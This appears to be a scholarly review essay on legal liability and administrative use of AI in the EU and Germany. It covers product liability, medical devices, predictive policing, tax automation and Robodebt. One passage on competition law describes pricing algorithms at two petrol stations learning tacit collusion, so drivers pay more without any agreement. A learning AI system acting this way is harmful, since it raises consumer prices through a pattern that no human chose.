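In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. The AI Liability Directive would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused the system's harmful output. The directive would not have helped the owner of the painting, because nobody in that case breached a duty. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

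The other proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It classes software, including AI systems, as a product, so manufacturers are liable for defects even if they are not at fault. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an app developer, compares his new position to a kettle manufacturer's. He points out that developers can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as they control the software, and that the old 500-euro threshold for property damage disappears. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, and they must take into account that a product may keep learning after it is sold.

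Strict liability closes much of the gap more simply than Schirmer's proposal does, because nobody has to look for fault in the machine. But the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one crushed painting may not be enough to prove that. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of private data. It would not cover a gallery that had stored its stock in the warehouse, the café's supplier, or a woman whom a bank's model had wrongly refused a loan.

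Germany narrowly met the deadline. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dates the vote in the German parliament to 8 October 2026, and the governing coalition announced that week in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the bill had passed. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and let consumers claim for lost data. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

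### Doctors, producers and private inspectors

Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor's chapter deals with medicine, where an injured patient may have a claim against the doctor, the producer or neither. She calls for a graduated model of liability, which seems to depend largely on how independently the system works. For example, a program might wrongly rate a melanoma as a harmless mole. If it only highlights suspicious areas and the dermatologist makes the diagnosis, ordinary malpractice law applies, and he is liable if he fell below the standard of a specialist. He may also be liable if he failed to tell the patient about known risks of the program, because consent is valid only if the patient is informed.

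If the program itself makes the diagnosis, from patterns the dermatologist cannot see, there may be nothing he should have done differently. He also could not have warned the patient about a malfunction nobody knew about. Molnár-Gábor therefore expects liability to fall increasingly on the producer as systems become more independent.

She sees obstacles there too. Under the German product liability act of 1989, a producer could escape liability if the defect arose after it sold the product, or if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences could help the producer of a system that changes as it learns. She concludes that patients generally have to deal with AI's particular risks on their own, and suggests using the legal relationship between doctor and patient to give doctors clearer duties when they use AI. The new directive strengthens the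 part of her model that covers producers. It removes the first defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the producer's control, but keeps the second, which member states may exclude only within limits.

Jabri's chapter covers the checks a medical device must pass before it reaches patients. She finds that the state lacks the expertise and equipment to inspect these devices itself, so it leaves the job to private companies called notified bodies. *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* explains that a device needs a CE mark, which the manufacturer may attach only after a conformity assessment. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that this assessment requires a notified body for software in risk class IIa.

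Manufacturers choose and pay their own notified bodies, which is a weakness. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a German woman's claim over breast implants made of industrial silicone (C-219/15). It held that a notified body had no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits, although it had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's current Medical Device Regulation requires unannounced visits.

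More visits may not solve the other problem Jabri identifies, that learning systems leave regulators with a "specific knowledge deficit". If a system keeps learning from new patients, the version that misses a tumour in November may not be the one inspectors tested in March. The AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes the provider described in advance, but this works only if the provider can predict what the system will learn. Until the Act's postponed duties apply to medical devices, inspectors rely mainly on the law that Jabri analysed.

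### Media, finance and competition

Krönke (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Media*, distinguishes protective from facilitative media regulation. Protective rules deal with illegal or unwanted content and determine who is responsible for it, or for a filter that blocks something lawful. Facilitative rules are meant to preserve diversity of opinion, for example where a platform's software might show people only views they already hold. Krönke thinks legislators may act on widespread fears of such long-term effects. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 contains both kinds of rule. Schneiders and Auler explain that its duties depend on a service's role, size and impact. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post, and the largest must offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. The facilitative part is fairly weak, since users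 who never change the setting may notice no difference.

Schemmel's chapter identifies AI's lack of auditability as one of the greatest difficulties for financial supervisors, who need to assess how market participants behave. The more opaque the models behind investment decisions become, the harder it is to judge the state of a market. He accepts that there are technical limits on reconstructing automated decisions, but insists on a "rudimentary explanation at the very least". He also considers a central AI agency impractical. The AI Act largely takes the same approach by leaving the supervision of banks' high-risk systems to financial regulators. But its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading. For trading algorithms, the main rule still dates from 2014 and lets supervisors demand a description of a firm's strategies and limits.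 A firm could probably comply without being able to explain why its model made a particular trade.

Hennemann, who writes on competition law, thinks companies should remain liable when software acts for them. But in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wettbewerbsrecht*, a 2018 article, he warned that strict liability for AI might harm innovation and discussed a limited form modelled on the liability of intermediaries. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the company's control and make the company liable for what the algorithm does. This resembles Schirmer's comparison of software to a servant, but gives the software no legal status.

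Attribution does not help, however, if nobody has broken a rule. If two petrol stations set prices with learning software, each program may learn that the other station matches every price cut within minutes. Both stations then stop cutting prices, and drivers pay more although nobody agreed to anything. Economists call this tacit collusion, and EU law prohibits only agreements and concerted practices. In *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Doerr (2025) considers tacit collusion among pricing algorithms feasible and increasingly likely, but argues that the existing legal framework can deal with it.

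## May public authorities let AI decide or enforce the law?

A city with 1,000 restaurants cannot inspect them all every month, so it has to choose which to visit. An experienced inspector relies on complaints, memory and hunches, and may visit some neighbourhoods more often than conditions in their kitchens justify. Yoan Hermstrüwer, whose chapter deals with administrative decisions under uncertainty, thinks machine learning can expose officials' biases and errors and make authorities fairer and more effective. But the software's designers also make value judgments, which are easy to miss because they look like technical settings. He argues that authorities will get the benefits only if administrative law addresses these judgments.

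### Prediction, causation and gaming

A model can predict which restaurants are dirty without showing where an inspection would help. Hermstrüwer gives the example of corruption. Suppose a few people take huge bribes and will carry on whatever the authority does, while many others take small bribes and would stop after a warning. The model ranks the first group as the higher risk, but the authority might prevent more harm by pursuing the second. To find out, it would have to compare similar people, or similar restaurants, with and without an intervention, ideally choosing at random where to intervene. Whether it would be proportionate to intervene only against the petty offenders is a separate legal question, and Hermstrüwer knows of no systematic analysis of it.

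People may also change their behaviour once they know what data the model uses. Hermstrüwer cites researchers who used online reviews to predict hygiene violations in Seattle restaurants. If a city used such predictions to send inspectors, an owner could post flattering reviews of his own restaurant and bad reviews of a rival's. Secrecy would make this harder, but according to the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, Hermstrüwer also worries that people do not know on what grounds they can contest a prediction or how to get a better one. A counterfactual explanation would show the owner what to change, which helps both honest and dishonest owners. Explaining predictions conflicts less with preventing manipulation if the model relies on things an owner can improve only by running a cleaner kitchen, such as the results of earlier inspections.

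### Weighing errors

Any model used to select restaurants for inspection will flag some clean kitchens and miss some dangerous ones. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In an example with invented figures, 50 of the 1,000 restaurants are dangerous, and the city can run its software at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants selected for inspection | 200 | 60 |
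| Dangerous restaurants caught | 45 | 30 |
| Needless inspections | 155 | 30 |
| Dangerous restaurants missed | 5 | 20 |

Suppose one missed danger is as bad as *w* needless inspections. Setting A's errors are then as bad as 155 + 5*w* needless inspections, and setting B's are as bad as 30 + 20*w*. A is better only if 15*w* is more than 125, that is, if one missed danger is worse than about 8.3 needless inspections.

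The data don't determine *w*. If an inspection takes an hour of the owner's time and a missed danger could put a dozen guests in hospital, most people would choose A. But if the city closed every selected restaurant at once, A would shut 155 safe businesses, and the case for it would be much weaker. A programmer who minimises the total number of errors to avoid choosing *w* has set it at 1. By that measure B is much better, with 50 errors to A's 160, but a program that never selected any restaurant would also make 50.

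German police law already has a rough rule for such cases. The worse the possible harm, the less certainty the authority needs. Officials apply this rule case by case without putting a number on it, but software needs a number in advance. The *European Review* reports that Hermstrüwer wants authorities to supervise the training of these models and to build basic legal constraints into the goals they optimise. This seems right, though a parliament is unlikely to write a figure like 8.3 into a statute. More realistically, the authority would choose the figure, record its reasons and defend them in court.

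### Cameras and the freedom to disobey

Errors matter more when the police use the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance* (Djeffal 2020) describes two German trials that Rademacher also discusses in his chapter on law enforcement. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, the Federal Police tested facial recognition cameras to pick particular people out of the crowd. In Mannheim, a camera system alerts the police when it detects movements that could be an assault or a theft, and can then follow the people involved from camera to camera.

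Rademacher is fairly optimistic about such technology. The *European Review* quotes his view that it already detects suspicious activities "better than human police officers ever could". He thinks legislators and police forces should consider using it if it works well enough, and how well it must work depends on the field.

That standard can be harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, and the police are looking for five of them. The software finds four of the five and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others. Even with so low an error rate, it produces about 100 false alarms, so roughly 96 per cent of the people it flags are not wanted by the police. That may be acceptable if an officer compares two photographs before acting, but not if she arrests everyone the software flags.

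The evidence on predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, is weaker still. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated PRECOBS, a German program that forecasts burglaries, and found at most moderate effects on crime. The police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart stopped using it because they had too few burglaries for reliable predictions. Officers also record more crime in the places where such programs direct them, so a mistaken forecast can appear correct.

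Rademacher's more original argument is that if technology let the police detect every offence, people would have to decide "if, where, and when" they wanted to preserve a freedom to disobey the law. There are reasons to preserve it, although nobody has a right to commit crimes and a victim gains nothing from her attacker's freedom. A driver may be justified in speeding to hospital with a dying passenger. Laws can also be bad, and people often discover this by breaking them. West Germany punished consensual sex between adult men until 1969, and perfect enforcement would have left few of those men free to argue for reform.

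These arguments apply much more strongly to technology that prevents an offence than to technology that detects one. Someone caught by a camera can still tell a judge that she had a good reason or that the rule is invalid. If her car won't start, or a filter deletes her post before anyone sees it, the rule is enforced before she can object. von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated law enforcement*, concentrates on the drawbacks of such preventive devices, including upload filters and cars that run only for a fit and sober driver, although she takes the value of compliance seriously. Guenther's *Perfect lawmaking and perfect legal compliance* takes up the more extreme hope that AI could eliminate deviant behaviour altogether, and critically examines what this would do to a democratic constitutional state. When German traffic law admitted highly automated cars in 2017, it required that the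 driver be able to override the system at any time, which preserves a little of the freedom Rademacher has in mind.

### The 2023 judgment and the AI Act

When the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software in February 2023, its main question was not how well the technology works. Statutes in Hesse and Hamburg let the police link previously separate databases and search across all of them, according to JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023). An officer could thus connect a suspect with a witness to an old accident or someone who had once reported a burglary.

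In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Court held that such an analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data the police use in it. The interference is more serious if the police originally collected the data by intrusive means, such as phone tapping, but its seriousness also depends on the analysis itself. *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities (the Datenschutzkonferenz), explains that what matters most here is the type and amount of data and the method of analysis. The Court singled out self-learning systems, which may make the interference more serious because they may develop suspicious patterns that no officer has thought of. According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023),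 the ruling requires an "identifiable danger". The two statutes had set the threshold too low for such far-reaching powers.

This partly contradicts Rademacher's standard. Software that finds more connections works better, but it also reveals more about people who have done nothing wrong, so the police need a stronger reason to use it. Accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The Court also kept the method Poscher criticises, which requires a separate justification for each use of data, and applied it to machine analysis without obvious difficulty. Poscher could fairly answer that the Court mainly graded the danger, which is what he wants courts to do.

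The Court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police had not yet used, but gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to amend its own, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*. The Court did not forbid the technology, and its president said that states could still create a legal basis for it. On the same day, Bavaria's interior minister announced a legal basis for the Bavarian police's analysis system, as Euro Security reported in *Herrmann* (2023).

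Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as those of PRECOBS. The word "solely" allows the same kind of evasion here as in Article 22 of the GDPR. A program that also uses other information may escape the ban, even if its prediction depends mostly on the profile.

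The Act also prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to avert a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Even for these purposes, they need a national statute and, except in emergencies, advance permission from a court or an independent authority. A permanent version of the Südkreuz trial that looked for everyone on a general wanted list would be unlawful. The Mannheim system probably falls outside the ban as long as it recognises movements and not identities.

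These exceptions partly answer Rademacher's question. A fare dodger can still walk through a station without a live camera identifying him, because the legislature thought his offence too minor to justify scanning everyone else. But the ban does not cover searches of recorded video, which the Act treats as high-risk. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, points out that the Act exempts the police from many duties but requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties, among others, to December 2027.

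### Tax returns and debt notices

Tax offices automate far more decisions than the police do. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to assess a return without an official reading it, unless there is a reason for a human to handle the case. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* (Braun Binder 2020) explains how this fits with an authority's duty to investigate the facts. Risk management software selects returns that show signs of error or evasion, and an official must check each of them.

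The tax authorities keep the software's technical details secret, so Braun Binder can only presume that it uses AI. They have a good reason for the secrecy, because taxpayers who knew the details could game the software. If they knew that it picked out expense claims above 1,000 euros, many would claim 990. But secrecy also prevents taxpayers from noticing if the software picks out, say, single parents more often than other people with similar returns. Braun Binder concludes that the greatest challenge is controlling the software.

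As a safeguard, tax officials also check returns chosen at random. If they saw only the returns that the software selected, they could find its needless alarms but would never learn what evasion it missed, so nobody could fill in the last row of a table like the one for the restaurants. Taxpayers can also ask for a human to review their return by making an entry in a special section of it. The AI Act will probably add little here, because under its recitals, systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement.

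Djeffal's chapter places such rules in a wider scheme, in which law limits technology, motivates its use and helps to design it. One limit is a rule that bars purely automated decisions about federal civil servants where these involve personal data. Law motivates the use of AI by requiring or encouraging it. For instance, when Germany's IT security agency examines the government's data traffic without a specific cause, it must do so automatically, and a human may look only after the software has found an anomaly. Djeffal also suggests that the right to good administration in the EU Charter could oblige authorities to use AI where it is faster and better. Law helps to design the technology itself when, for example, it requires the police to build data protection into their systems from the start.

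Djeffal's example of failure comes from Australia, where a government agency matched its records against tax data and sent people automated letters about supposed debts. Anyone who did not object received a demand for payment. He reports that the agency opened as many as 50 times the previous number of cases, could no longer answer people's questions and passed their calls to a private call centre, and that poor and vulnerable people suffered most.

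The scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, mostly reclaimed welfare payments, not the tax debts Djeffal writes of. Its main error was to average people's income over the year. If a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits in the second half, the software spread her income evenly over 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she was on benefits. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

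Anyone could have checked the arithmetic, so the system was not a black box. The agency did the damage by treating a rough estimate as proof and leaving people to disprove it. Of Djeffal's three functions, design would have helped most. For example, a rule could have let the software open a case but not demand money until an official had seen actual payslips.

### Software from outside the state

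In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Tech*, Buchholtz (2020) is concerned with who writes legal tech software. She uses the term for any algorithm-based technology in legal matters, from automated contracts to programs that advise judges. She warns, as quoted in the *European Review*, that companies develop it "far beyond state control", and that many of the programmers work for a few dominant firms that are not directly accountable to anyone outside them.

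One of her examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Loomis could not examine how the program calculated the score because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court still upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that the score had not determined it, but required warnings about the program's limits in future cases. Police in the German state of Hesse similarly depend on a private company, the American firm Palantir, for their analysis software, as Reuters reported in *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023).

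Buchholtz proposes "legal protection by design", in which developers build legal principles into hardware and software. Statutes would require this and make developers liable where necessary. She rejects simple commands from the state and wants regulators to communicate with developers. She also insists that legal tech needs both law and "the human factor" to satisfy the rule of law.

Her proposal gives considerable power to the programmers she worries about, because they would have to translate principles such as fairness into code. It can work only if the state employs people who can check the translation. The human factor also has a weakness, because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation even when they have reasons to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. An official with 80 files on her desk also has little incentive to disagree with the software.

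### German rules on automated decisions in 2026

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act is still the general rule. It requires a legal basis for full automation and prohibits it where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose whether and how to act, for example whether to close a restaurant or warn its owner. A margin of assessment is the freedom of an expert body to judge whether a condition is met, as in the appraisal of a civil servant.

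Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that authorities have hardly used full automation. Their main examples under section 35a are notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. Most official systems are also deterministic, meaning they follow fixed steps that an official can trace. Machine-learning models that decide cases alone therefore remain largely hypothetical in general administration.

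Section 35a doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones very well. Some statutes leave the authority no discretion but use terms such as "prevailing public interest", which software cannot apply sensibly. Conversely, traffic systems on German motorways already set binding speed limits, although the underlying regulation gives the authority discretion. Djeffal says that lawyers reconcile this with section 35a by treating the traffic rule as a special provision that overrides it. No court had tested this solution when he wrote. He finds it unhelpful because neither a ban nor a blanket permission gives authorities guidance on how to protect people's rights when software exercises discretion.

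Tax and social welfare law have their own, more flexible provisions, which allow automation unless an individual case calls for an official. Seven states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 omits the ban on automating discretion. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer advice and hearings with a human whose contact details are easy to find. This is closer to what Djeffal asked for, and it would probably have helped Robodebt's victims more than section 35a, which would not have ruled out automating the debt calculations because they involve no discretion. One federal rule does address mistakes like Robodebt's. It requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would not find, such as a job that ended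 in June.

If an authority ignores section 35a, its decision is unlawful but usually not void, so the person affected must challenge it in time. Scholars think the decision may be void if the software exercised discretion that the law reserves to a human.

German law puts few limits on software that only advises an official, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find such software already in use in many fields. Section 35a therefore does not cover an official who confirms 200 recommendations a day, however little she thinks about each one. In SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice looked at how heavily the decision-maker relies on the machine, so the judgment may bring some of these cases under Article 22 of the GDPR. But the claimant would have to show how much the official relied on the recommendation, and the file will normally record only that she approved it.
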